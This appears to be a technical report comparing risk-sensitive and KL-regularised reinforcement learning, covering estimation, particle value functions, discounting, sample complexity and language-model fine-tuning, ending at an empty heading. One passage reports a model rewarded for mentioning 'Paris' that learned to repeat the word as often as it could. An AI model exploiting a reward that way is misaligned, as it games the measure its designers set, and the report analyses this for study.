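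A designer usually starts with the control cost, the noise and an attitude to risk, and can then solve the two conditions for $b$ and $\alpha$. This gives $b = \beta_0+\beta$ and $\alpha = \beta_0/(\beta_0+\beta)$, as in van den Broek and colleagues' solution. In the example with $c = \sigma^2 = 1$ and final reward $-\tfrac12x^2$, a risk parameter of −0.5 gives $b = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$. With one unit of time left, the control that reproduces the target is $-x/3$. Doubling it gives $-2x/3$, which agrees with the earlier formula.

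The framework requires $b$ to be positive, so $\beta$ must be greater than $-\beta_0$, although Kataoka and colleagues describe it as suitable for arbitrary attitudes to risk. This condition excludes the agents with $\beta = -1$ and $-1.5$ in the example, but the path integral still gives their controls.

They also argue that higher orders make the controller avoid paths that are improbable under the target, and that lower orders make it cover more of the target. The order matters only if the controller cannot match the target, for example because it is limited to controls that a small neural network can represent. Unrestricted control that meets the assumptions can normally match the target. The divergence is then zero at every order, and risk sensitivity comes from the target's exponent and the change of scale. The paper proves the equivalence but does not test an algorithm, and it leaves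 solution methods to future work.

The match ties the control cost $c$ to both the noise and the risk parameter $\beta$. If a designer keeps $b$ fixed and makes $\beta$ more negative, $c$ falls. The controller then pushes harder, partly because it is more risk-averse and partly because the lower $c$ penalises effort less. If $c$ represents fuel, the designer has to keep it fixed and change the target instead. In several dimensions, even this may not work, because Kappen's noise condition still applies.

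In *Linearly Solvable Markov Games*, Dvijotham and Todorov remove the requirement that control and noise act in the same directions. In their game, the controller and an adversary reshape a distribution over control inputs, and KL penalties make their optimal changes cancel. The Bellman equation is then linear in the value itself for any noisy system, and the controller can use its part of the solution even when there is no adversary. However, this method fixes the level of pessimism, which in a deterministic system corresponds to $\beta = -\beta_0$. On a standard task with a car on a hill, the resulting control law looked very similar to the risk-neutral one.

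## Learning the two objectives from samples

The calculations so far used exact probabilities, but an agent without a model of its environment must estimate its objective from sampled runs. The estimation is much harder for the risk-sensitive value than for the KL-regularised value.

### A logarithm outside the average

The KL-regularised value of a policy $\pi$ is the average of one number per run:

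$$R(\tau) - \frac1\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The agent knows both policies, so it can compute this number from a single run, and the mean over several runs is an unbiased estimate. The risk-sensitive value is the logarithm of an average. The obvious estimate from $m$ runs is

$$\hat V = \frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\beta R_i}\Big).$$

By Jensen's inequality, this estimate is too low on average for positive $\beta$ and too high for negative $\beta$. Jonnalagadda and colleagues note that the bias shrinks like $1/m$ and makes a risk-averse agent too optimistic. With a single run, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the estimate is that run's return. For the coin that pays 0 or 10, at $\beta = 0.5$, the true value is 8.63, and the estimate averages 5 with one run, 6.81 with two and 8.51 with ten.

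Rare returns make the risk-sensitive value harder to estimate. The lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.01 has a risk-sensitive value of 5.40 at $\beta = 1$. There is a 37% chance that 100 trials include no win, and the estimate is then 0. Over many batches of 100, the estimate averages 3.64. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 9,800 trials, whereas 100 are enough to estimate the ticket's expected reward with the same precision. A risk-averse agent has a similar problem with a 1% chance of losing 10, because a sample with no loss makes the gamble look free of risk.

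The exponentials can also overflow. The largest single-precision number is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The best return in Cliffworld is 88, so at $\beta = 1$ its exponential is $e^{88} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which barely fits. At $\beta = 2$ it is $e^{176}$, which is too large. A program can avoid overflow within one batch by subtracting the largest return from every return before exponentiating. Maddison and colleagues point out that an algorithm that stores exponentiated values has to cap the returns instead.

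Gradients have the same asymmetry. The gradient of the KL-regularised value is the average of the number above times $\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and one run gives an unbiased estimate of it. The gradient of the risk-sensitive value is

$$\nabla V_\beta(\pi) = \frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\beta R}]}\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

and its denominator is an unknown average over all runs. Dropping the denominator leaves an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\beta R}]$, but Maddison and colleagues warn that the errors are large over long horizons.

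In a deterministic environment, the return minus the penalty is the same in every run of the optimal KL-regularised policy, so a single run gives the risk-sensitive value of the reference policy. The remaining difficulty is finding the optimal policy.

### Learning from one transition at a time

Many algorithms update their estimates after every step rather than at the end of a run. They need a target that is correct on average and can be computed from one observed transition. Whether such a target exists depends on the logarithm's position, inside or outside the expectation.

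In KL-regularised control, the logarithm is of an average over actions. The agent has the reference policy and its own value estimates, so it can compute the logarithm exactly and needs samples only for the average over next states. G-learning and soft Q-learning both use this target. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues applied soft Q-learning to neural networks in 2017, with a uniform reference. Their soft actor–critic, from 2018, handles continuous actions by training a separate policy network and sampling an action $a'$ from it, which replaces the logarithm with the ELBO for that single choice of action.

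In risk-sensitive control, the expectation inside the logarithm also runs over next states, whose probabilities the agent does not know. One sampled next state gives $\frac1\beta\log e^{\beta V(s')} = V(s')$, so a naive update loses the risk sensitivity. Learning the exponential of the value avoids this problem because its recursion is a plain average. Vivek Borkar published a Q-learning algorithm for exponential utility in 2002. A later version, from *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020), keeps a running average of $e^{\beta(r+V(s'))}$ and takes its logarithm to recover $Q$.

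| Method | Learned quantity | Target from one transition |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning, G-learning | $Q(s,a)$ | $r + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}\rho(a' \mid s')\,e^{\beta Q(s',a')}$ |
| Soft actor–critic | $Q(s,a)$ and $\pi$ | $r + \gamma\big(Q(s',a') - \frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a' \mid s')}{\rho(a' \mid s')}\big)$ |
| Risk-sensitive Q-learning | $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$ | $e^{\beta(r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'))}$ |
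| Z-learning | $z(s)$ | $e^{\beta r}z(s')$ |

Z-learning, which Todorov introduced with linearly solvable problems, solves a KL-regularised problem but has the target of a risk-sensitive one. The agent watches the passive dynamics and updates

$$z(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,z(s) + \alpha\,e^{\beta r(s)}z(s').$$

It does not need to maximise over actions or estimate a separate value for each one, because the desirability already determines the optimal controls. Like Kappen's sampling method, it gives poor estimates when few uncontrolled runs succeed.

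Todorov compared Z-learning with Q-learning on grids. To make the comparison fair, he paired each linearly solvable problem with one that had ordinary actions and the same optimal values. In every state of the second problem, one action reproduced the optimal transition probabilities, and the other actions permuted them. Both algorithms learned from the same random policy, with learning rates tuned separately. They converged equally fast on a small grid, but Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one. Todorov notes that exploring less randomly would improve Q-learning, and that Z-learning would also benefit if it used importance sampling.

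### Particle value functions

Maddison and colleagues estimate a bound on the risk-sensitive value instead of the value itself. They use a particle filter, whose particles are $K$ copies of the agent, to get an unbiased estimate of the bound.

1. Start all $K$ particles in state $s$. Each chooses an action from $\pi$ and gets a reward $r$, which gives it the weight $e^{\beta r}$.
2. Record the average weight, $Z_0$.
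3. For the next step, each particle picks a parent at random from the $K$ current particles, with probability proportional to their weights. It then moves to a next state drawn from the parent's state and action.
4. Each particle chooses an action and gets a new weight from its new reward alone. Record the average weight $Z_t$, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until step $T$.
5. Return $\frac1\beta\sum_t\log Z_t$.

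The particle value function is the expected output. For positive $\beta$ it never exceeds the risk-sensitive value, because the product of the $Z_t$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\beta R}]$.

To see why, let $W_t(s)$ be the average of $e^{\beta \times \text{rewards from step } t}$, as in the multiplicative Bellman equation. At the last step, the expected value of $Z_T$ is the average of $W_T$ over the particles' states. Suppose the corresponding statement holds from step $t+1$ onwards. If the particles at step $t$ have weights $w_j$, states $s_j$ and actions $a_j$, then resampling gives

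$$Z_t \times \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}(s') \mid s_j,a_j]}{\sum_j w_j} = \frac1K\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}(s') \mid s_j,a_j].$$

The sum of the weights cancels because $Z_t = \frac1K\sum_j w_j$. Averaging over the actions gives the mean of $W_t(s_j)$, so the statement also holds from step $t$. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1\beta\sum_t\log Z_t\Big] \le \frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t Z_t\Big] = V_\beta(\pi).$$

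For negative $\beta$ the inequality reverses. With one particle the bound is the expected return, and it approaches the risk-sensitive value as the number of particles $K$ grows. Maddison and colleagues left open whether the bound always increases with $K$ or with $\beta$.

This bound has close relatives in variational inference. The importance-weighted autoencoder of Burda and colleagues (2016) bounds a log marginal likelihood by the expected logarithm of an average over $K$ sampled hidden values. VIMCO, by Mnih and Rezende (2016), is a method for training on such bounds. Applied to control, it uses $K$ independent runs:

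$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{\beta R_i}\Big)\Big].$$

The ordinary ELBO gets closer to the marginal likelihood when $q$ improves, whereas these bounds can also get closer through more samples.

Resampling can help because it takes the logarithm at every step instead of once at the end. Two tosses of the coin that pays 0 or 10 have a total value of 17.25 at $\beta = 0.5$. The particle value function is 13.63 with two particles, while two independent runs give a bound of 12.89. However, resampling needs a simulator that can copy a state from one particle to another.

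The $K$ particles together form an ordinary decision process with reward $\frac1\beta\log Z_t$, so standard policy-gradient methods apply. The simplest is REINFORCE, which changes the probabilities of a run's actions in proportion to the run's return.

### The two-state trap and Cliffworld

In Maddison and colleagues' two-state example, gradient ascent on the expected return, $\frac32p^2 - 2p + 1$, ends at the worse solution $p = 1$ if $p$, the probability of staying in the current state, starts above 2/3. Suppose that staying once and leaving once earns 0 in either order, which fits this formula. The dividing point for the risk-sensitive value is then

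$$p = \frac{e^\beta-1}{e^{\beta/2}+e^\beta-2}.$$

It rises from 0.67 near $\beta = 0$ to 0.79 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.93 at $\beta = 5$, so fewer starting points lead to the trap.

Cliffworld has a similar trap on a larger scale. Early in training, going east usually ends in a fall, so an agent that maximises expected return learns to avoid going east, even though it needs to. If one of four particles falls, with reward −100, while the others take ordinary steps with reward −1, the average reward is −25.75, but the log-average-exponential at $\beta = 1$ is only −1.29. The next resampling almost certainly replaces the fallen particle with a copy of a survivor.

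Maddison and colleagues trained policies with a separate set of action probabilities for every cell and time step. They tried six values of $\beta$ from −1 to 2, up to eight particles, and four learning rates. With four particles, higher values of $\beta$ gave policies that covered more of the grid and eventually solved the task. REINFORCE on the expected return never solved it, even with 64 agents.

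VIMCO also solved Cliffworld in most of the settings where particle value functions did. With three particles at $\beta = 1$, some of the eight runs with particle value functions succeeded, but no VIMCO run did. Where VIMCO could solve the task, it did so more reliably than particle value functions. The results are therefore stronger evidence for risk-seeking training in this task than for resampling. Cliffworld is also deterministic, which suits a risk-seeking agent.

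### Discounting

Discounting creates two versions of the risk-sensitive objective. The first applies exponential utility once, to the whole discounted return $\sum_t\gamma^tr_t$. If $R'$ is the discounted return from the next step onwards, then

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta\gamma R'}\big] = \gamma\,V_{\gamma\beta}(R').$$

The risk parameter shrinks to $\gamma^t\beta$ after $t$ steps, so the agent becomes less sensitive to risk over time, and its best action in a state can depend on the time step. If it replanned later with the original $\beta$, it might abandon its earlier plan.

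The second version applies the risk-sensitive value separately at each step and keeps $\beta$ fixed:

$$U(s) = \max_a\Big\{r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\beta U(s')}\Big\}.$$

This equation has a unique solution, and some policy that does not change over time is optimal. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, describe the choice between the whole-return and step-by-step versions as a matter of modelling. The whole-return version is easier to interpret, but it may let an agent enter dangerous states as long as the total risk stays acceptable. The step-by-step version discourages such states throughout, but it can make the agent too cautious.

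The step-by-step value also depends on when the agent learns the outcome. If a fair coin flip gives a reward of 0 or 10 at step 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted return is 1.74.

| β | Whole-return value | Step-by-step value, coin tossed at step 1 | Step-by-step value, coin tossed at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2.42 | 2.48 | 3.01 |

The payments are the same in both cases, but a risk-averse agent gains from an early toss and a risk-seeking agent from a late one. A designer who cares only about the final total has no reason to want the timing of the toss to matter to the agent.

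Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and discount factor, the gap between the two versions shrinks at least in proportion to $|\beta|$. They also propose an algorithm for the step-by-step version. It changes all the policy's parameters at once in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and uses a critic to estimate the value of each change. It then moves the parameters towards the change with the higher estimate.

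The critic has to deal with the logarithm over next states. It learns a model $q(s' \mid s)$ of the transitions under the current policy and uses the bound from the Gibbs formula,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta U(s')}\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[\beta U(s')] - \mathrm{KL}(q,p).$$

The bound is exact only when $q$ is the true distribution $p$ reweighted by $e^{\beta U}$. But the algorithm trains $q$ to predict the observed transitions, so $q$ approaches $p$ and the right side of the bound becomes the plain average. The algorithm also replaces the KL term with $-\log q(s' \mid s)$, which does not vanish when $q = p$. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge that the critic then learns ordinary expected values for a modified reward. In this report's units, the modified reward is lower by $\gamma/\beta$ for each nat of entropy in the next-state distribution.

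For negative $\beta$ this becomes a bonus. A critic with an accurate model would then favour unpredictable transitions, even though it was meant to be risk-averse, unless all transitions were equally unpredictable. Differences between the trained policies may therefore reflect this entropy term as well as the intended attitude to risk.

In a cliff-walking task with five random seeds, the risk-averse agent ($\beta = -0.01$) kept furthest from the cliff and took 17.0 steps on average. The risk-neutral agent took 15.5 and the risk-seeking agent 15.0. A baseline based on Borkar's Q-learning showed the same pattern, with 20.5 steps at $\beta = -0.01$ and 15.5 at $\beta = 0.01$, so the entropy term is not needed to explain the pattern.

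In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the risk-averse controller kept blood glucose stable although it could not observe meals. A risk-neutral soft actor-critic caused fatal hypoglycaemia in the simulated patient.

The third test was a stock portfolio, trained on data from 2013 to 2019, validated on 2020 and tested on 2021 to 2023. All three risk-averse settings made money, while every risk-neutral or risk-seeking setting ($\beta \ge 0$) lost at least half. The risk-neutral setting lost 90%, more than any risk-seeking one, so risk-seeking alone cannot explain the losses. The setting chosen on the 2020 data, $\beta = -0.01$, gained 22% with a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 0.06. A method that models the whole distribution of returns and optimises CVaR gained 47% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.66. Jonnalagadda and colleagues claim only that their method is simpler and easier to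 adjust.

### How many samples learning takes

Better algorithms can only partly reduce the number of samples needed to learn about rare events. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and an action earns the full $H$ with probability $e^{-\beta H}$ and nothing otherwise. Its risk-sensitive value is about $\frac1\beta\log2$. At $\beta = 1$ and $H = 20$, that is 0.69, but the agent would have to try the action about 485 million times to expect one success. Until it sees a success, the agent cannot tell this action from one that is worth nothing.

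Fei and colleagues turned this kind of difficulty into a lower bound on regret, the total value an agent loses while it learns. After $T$ steps, for large enough $H$ and enough episodes, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order

$$\frac{e^{|\beta|H/2}-1}{|\beta|}\sqrt{T\log T}.$$

The risk-sensitive value of an episode lies between 0 and $H$, so the exponential factor in the lower bound does not come from the units in which value is measured. Even an agent that learns nothing has a regret of at most $T$, so the lower bound implies that a guarantee proportional to $\sqrt T$ is of little use until $T$ is of order $e^{|\beta|H}$.

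Fei and colleagues' algorithms explore by optimism, giving a bonus to actions tried less often. The bonus applies to the estimate of $e^{\beta Q}$, so the algorithm adds it when $\beta$ is positive and subtracts it when $\beta$ is negative. The exponent in their upper bounds on regret contains $H^2$ where the lower bound has $H$, although they call the upper bounds nearly optimal. At $|\beta| = 0.1$ and $H = 10$, the exponential factor is about 6.5 in the lower bound and $10^{12}$ in the upper bound. *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) improved the upper bounds by working with the recursion for $e^{\beta V}$.

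Exploration is not the only source of the cost. Mortensen and Talebi study the step-by-step objective with a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, they prove that learning the optimal values to within $\varepsilon$ takes at least about

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2\beta^2}\,e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$$

samples in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum has the same lower bound. At $|\beta| = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the exponential is about 485 million. For risk-neutral control, the corresponding factor is $(1-\gamma)^{-3} = 8{,}000$.

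Mortensen and Talebi analyse an algorithm that samples every state–action pair equally often, builds a model from the observed frequencies and solves the model by value iteration. Their upper bound had twice the exponent of the lower bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) shows by a sharper analysis that the same algorithm matches the lower bound's exponent, leaving only a polynomial gap in $1/(1-\gamma)$.

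#### The cost of KL-regularised control

KL-regularised control has no exponential cost of this kind. Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ now stand for the effective horizon. Liu proves that the same approach of building a model and solving it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the KL-regularised optimum from about

$$\frac{SA\,H^3}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,1/\beta\}}$$

samples, and that no algorithm can do substantially better when $\varepsilon$ is below about $\min\{H,\beta H^2\}$. For $\varepsilon$ below $1/\beta$, the cost grows like $1/\varepsilon$, whereas for ordinary control it grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$.

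The rate is faster because the optimal policy changes smoothly with the estimated values. Suppose two actions are equally good, but the agent overestimates one by 0.1. At $\beta = 1$ with a uniform reference, it chooses that action with probability 0.525 instead of 0.5, which lowers the KL-regularised value by 0.00125. Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

This advantage holds only when the KL-regularised value is itself the goal. If the penalty only serves to approximate the highest expected return, its weight $1/\beta$ must be about $\varepsilon/(H\log A)$, which is small enough to bring back the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate.

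Liu's result also assumes known rewards, a simulator and a separate estimate for each state–action pair. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn online with a model too simple to represent the rewards exactly. Its regret bounds include an extra term for the approximation error. For problems with several steps, the paper assumes rather than proves that the agent's confidence estimates are valid.

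#### The jackpot problem

Liu's jackpot problem allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of inference. The choice is between a modest steady reward and a tiny chance of a larger one, the jackpot. The learner must determine whether the jackpot's probability is zero or $e^{-\beta H/2}$. With up to $\frac13e^{\beta H/2}$ samples per state–action pair, the chance of seeing at least one jackpot is at most a third.

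For $\beta H \ge 32$ and $\gamma \ge 0.75$, the exact posterior's probability of choosing the jackpot action differs by at least 0.9 between these two cases. Any estimate of this probability therefore has an average error of at least 0.3 in one of them. At $\beta H = 32$, this holds for up to about 3 million samples per pair. The KL-regularised policy changes by less than one in a million between the two cases, so learning it doesn't require telling them apart.

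Liu's simulations used smaller values, with $\beta H$ up to 20. The estimate of the exact posterior stayed far from the truth until the number of samples per pair was of order $e^{\beta H/2}$. The error in the KL-regularised policy was below 0.1 with eight or more samples.

This is a second reason, besides the exact posterior's optimism, to keep the true transition probabilities in the variational posterior. The argument applies only when transitions are random. In an environment known to be deterministic, one sample of each state–action pair reveals all the transitions, so with a simulator both objectives can be learned from equally few samples.

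### Uncertainty about the environment itself

An agent that learns from its own experience also has to decide what to find out. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the usual form of control as inference does not account for this. The "posterior" it gets by conditioning on imagined success is not the agent's probability, given the data, that an action is the best one.

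Their example has $N$ actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to $N$ give slightly less. Action 2 always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent does not know which. If there are more than three rounds, the best plan for the worst case is to try action 2 first. This loses at most 3 in total reward compared with knowing action 2's reward in advance.

Control as inference weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward. If both possibilities are equally likely, action 2 has an expected reward of 0, lower than that of any other action. With 100 actions, 98 of which have a reward of 0.9, the agent picks action 2 with probability 0.4% at $\beta = 1$. Until it picks action 2, it learns nothing and its policy stays the same.

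Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does much better. In each round, the agent draws one possible environment from its beliefs and acts as if that environment were real. It therefore tries action 2 with probability ½ per round, and its average regret is 2.

K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, stays closer to control as inference. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, describes it as giving the agent a risk-seeking exponential utility over its beliefs about the environment. For a single choice, let $\mu(a)$ be the unknown expected reward of action $a$. The method replaces its average with

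$$K(a) = \frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{beliefs}}\big[e^{\beta\mu(a)}\big],$$

and chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta K(a)}$. In the example with 100 actions, this changes the effect of $\beta$:

| β | Probability of trying action 2 under control as inference | Probability of trying action 2 under K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.17% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 55% |

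Once the agent has tried action 2, it knows the reward, so $K$ equals that reward and the bonus disappears. In problems with several steps, a Bellman equation carries the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent will also take steps that lead to something unknown.

K-learning is risk-seeking about the agent's uncertainty over expected rewards, but not about randomness in the rewards themselves. If the agent knows that a lottery ticket pays 10 with probability 1%, the expected reward is certain and $K = 0.1$. For the earlier machine, which the agent believes has a 1% chance of always paying 10, $K = 5.40$ at $\beta = 1$. The exact posterior would value the ticket and the machine equally. K-learning values the machine more highly, but for a fixed $\beta$ it shares the exact posterior's fault of favouring the machine over a safe 2 even in the last round.

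O'Donoghue's *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2021) proves that the average regret of K-learning grows at most like $\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors and a power of the episode length. This is consistent with Fei and colleagues' exponential lower bound, because they measure regret in risk-sensitive value, whereas O'Donoghue measures it in ordinary return and K-learning uses risk-seeking only to guide exploration.

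Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, address the original criticism within the inference approach. They infer the probability, given the agent's data, that the optimal policy visits each state and action. Computing this exactly is intractable, so they approximate it variationally. The approximation is again a choice of distribution, but it represents the agent's real uncertainty about the environment.

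## The two objectives in language model training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the corresponding Markov decision process, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This transition is deterministic, so all the randomness in an answer comes from the model's choice of tokens. For a single prompt, the policy therefore determines the whole distribution over trajectories, a condition most control problems don't meet.

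Any distribution over answers of bounded length is a product of token probabilities, so some policy produces the exact posterior. For each prompt, the best KL-regularised value therefore equals the risk-sensitive value of the reference policy, which is usually the model before this stage of training.

The prompt is random too, but the model does not choose it, so training methods compute a value for each prompt and average the values. A single exponential average over prompts and answers would make easy prompts more common in the posterior, just as conditioning on success favours lucky start states. The reward must also depend only on the prompt and the answer. A program that checks the result meets this requirement, but a human rater whose standards vary does not.

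### Agents that call tools

An agent that searches the web or calls other software receives text that it did not write and that may be random, so the policy no longer determines the whole trajectory.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bayesian view to agents whose weights cannot be changed. The prior is the fixed model together with its environment. The method runs several copies of the agent as a particle filter, and a separate network estimates each copy's future reward. In simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting alone. With enough copies, it also beat group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

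Hwang and colleagues treat the best KL-regularised policy and the reweighted distribution over trajectories as the same. They differ when tools return random results, because reweighting also changes the probabilities of those results. This does little harm when the method actually runs several copies of the agent and keeps a run that got lucky results, but an agent with only one attempt can't choose among outcomes this way.

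A single reward of 0 or 1 at the end offers some protection even then. In that case

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\beta R}\big] = 1 + (e^\beta-1)\,\Pr(\text{success}),$$

so the policy with the highest risk-sensitive value is also the one most likely to succeed. Partial credit removes this protection. Suppose an agent can give a partial answer worth 0.5 or call a tool that yields a perfect answer, worth 1, a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. At $\beta = 5$, the exponential average is 15.7 for the tool and 12.2 for the partial answer, although the tool's expected reward is only 0.1.

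### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model to predict which of two texts a person prefers, then trains the language model to score well on it, usually with a KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. In one experiment from 2021, a model received a reward of 1 for any text that contained the word "Paris". It ended up repeating the word as often as it could, although extra mentions earned nothing.

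With the KL penalty, the optimum for each prompt is the exact posterior, also called the tilted distribution, which is the original model $\rho$ reweighted by $e^{\beta r}$. Korbak and colleagues conclude from the parallel with Bayesian inference that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate problems. Training with the penalty approximates the target by variational inference. Generating texts from the original model and discarding the unacceptable ones approximates a target by sampling, without any training.

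They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework, because reward maximisation alone causes collapse and some methods that match a target without maximising reward work well, including one that minimises the KL divergence in the other direction. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, likewise found that imitating samples weighted by the exponential of their reward performed about as well as standard baselines. But for the KL-regularised objective itself, the two descriptions are algebraically identical, so no experiment on that objective can favour one over the other.

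Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why expected reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The tilted distributions have this property when $\beta$ is small or rewards are normally distributed. If the reward has standard deviation $\sigma$ under the original model, tilting raises its mean by about $\beta\sigma^2$ and produces a divergence of about $\beta^2\sigma^2/2$, so the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. But a partly trained model need not match any tilted distribution, so this can be only part of the explanation.

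The most direct objection appears in the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, Korbak's blog version of the paper. One commenter argues that a model should often give the single answer that looks best, and that anyone who wants variety should put it in the reward. This commenter considers the penalty useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up. Another replies that staying close to the original model matters whenever the feedback is unreliable. A third asks about models that query a search engine. Korbak answers that collapse to one best action per state is arguably right for a decision-maker, but that a conversational source of knowledge may have good reason to stay close to the language it learned from.

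### Correct answers and lost diversity

Many reasoning models learn from a verifier that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that all policies that are always correct then have the same expected reward. A policy that always repeats one correct answer scores 1, and so does a policy that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

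A KL penalty breaks the tie. Let $p$ be the reference model's probability of a correct answer. The tilted distribution multiplies the odds of being correct by $e^\beta$, which gives an accuracy of

$$\mu = \frac{p\,e^\beta}{1-p+p\,e^\beta},$$

and it leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference with the incorrect answers removed. If the reference gives three correct answers with probabilities 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the filtered model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference, $-\log p$.

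The same $\beta$ produces different accuracies for different reference models. A target accuracy of 90% requires $\beta = 4.4$ if the reference model is right 10% of the time and $\beta = 2.2$ if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the accuracy and calculating $\beta$ from it.

Training often reduces diversity in practice, although in theory a weak KL penalty preserves it. A common measure of diversity is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Several studies have found that training with verifiers raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k for large $k$ below the original model's.

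Dymetman attributes the loss of diversity to the limits of the trained network. When $\beta$ is large, the KL penalty has little weight, so a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of diversity. A network that cannot represent the filtered model may get the highest accuracy by memorising a few correct answers.

In a small example of this effect, sequences have three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens agree. The reference is correct 35% of the time. The trained policy conditions each token only on the one before it, so it cannot compare the last token with the first. At $\beta = 5$, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At $\beta = 10$, it puts 97% on one sequence. The filtered model puts about half its probability on the six correct sequences whose middle token differs from the other two, such as 010.

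Minimising the KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy avoids this collapse. But the resulting policy is correct only about 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference, so the restricted policy has to trade accuracy for diversity. Under gradient ascent at large $\beta$, even a policy class that contained the filtered model collapsed, so the network's limits are not the only cause of the collapse.

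Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the direction of the divergence. They add a term to GRPO that trains the policy's relative preferences within a group of sampled answers to match a distribution proportional to the exponential of reward. On hard optimisation problems stated in text, this raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. The result supports training for diversity, but it is weak evidence about direction because, by their own argument, GRPO's implicit target puts all its probability on the best answer, and minimising the KL divergence in either direction would reproduce that target. Their method also changes the target and uses a squared-error loss rather than a KL divergence.

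#### Code that computes a different penalty

Some training runs with a nominal KL penalty do not optimise the KL-regularised value. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found errors in widely used open-source code and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. Programs often estimate the divergence from sampled answers and then differentiate the estimate, which ignores how the policy affects which answers are sampled. For the simplest estimate, $\log(\pi/\rho)$, the resulting gradient is zero on average, so the penalty only adds noise.

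A popular lower-variance estimate instead produces the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. For a single choice, the policy then converges to

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\beta\,(c - r(y))},$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference is correct 10% of the time and $\beta = 10$, this policy is correct 91% of the time, whereas the tilted distribution is correct 99.96% of the time.

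Another error is to differentiate each token's penalty separately, which misses an early token's effect on later penalties. The KL divergence between two distributions over answers is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, and an early token changes which later tokens are likely. Tang and Munos recommend treating the log ratio as a negative reward, as in the standard policy gradient.

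### From exponential utility to maximum likelihood

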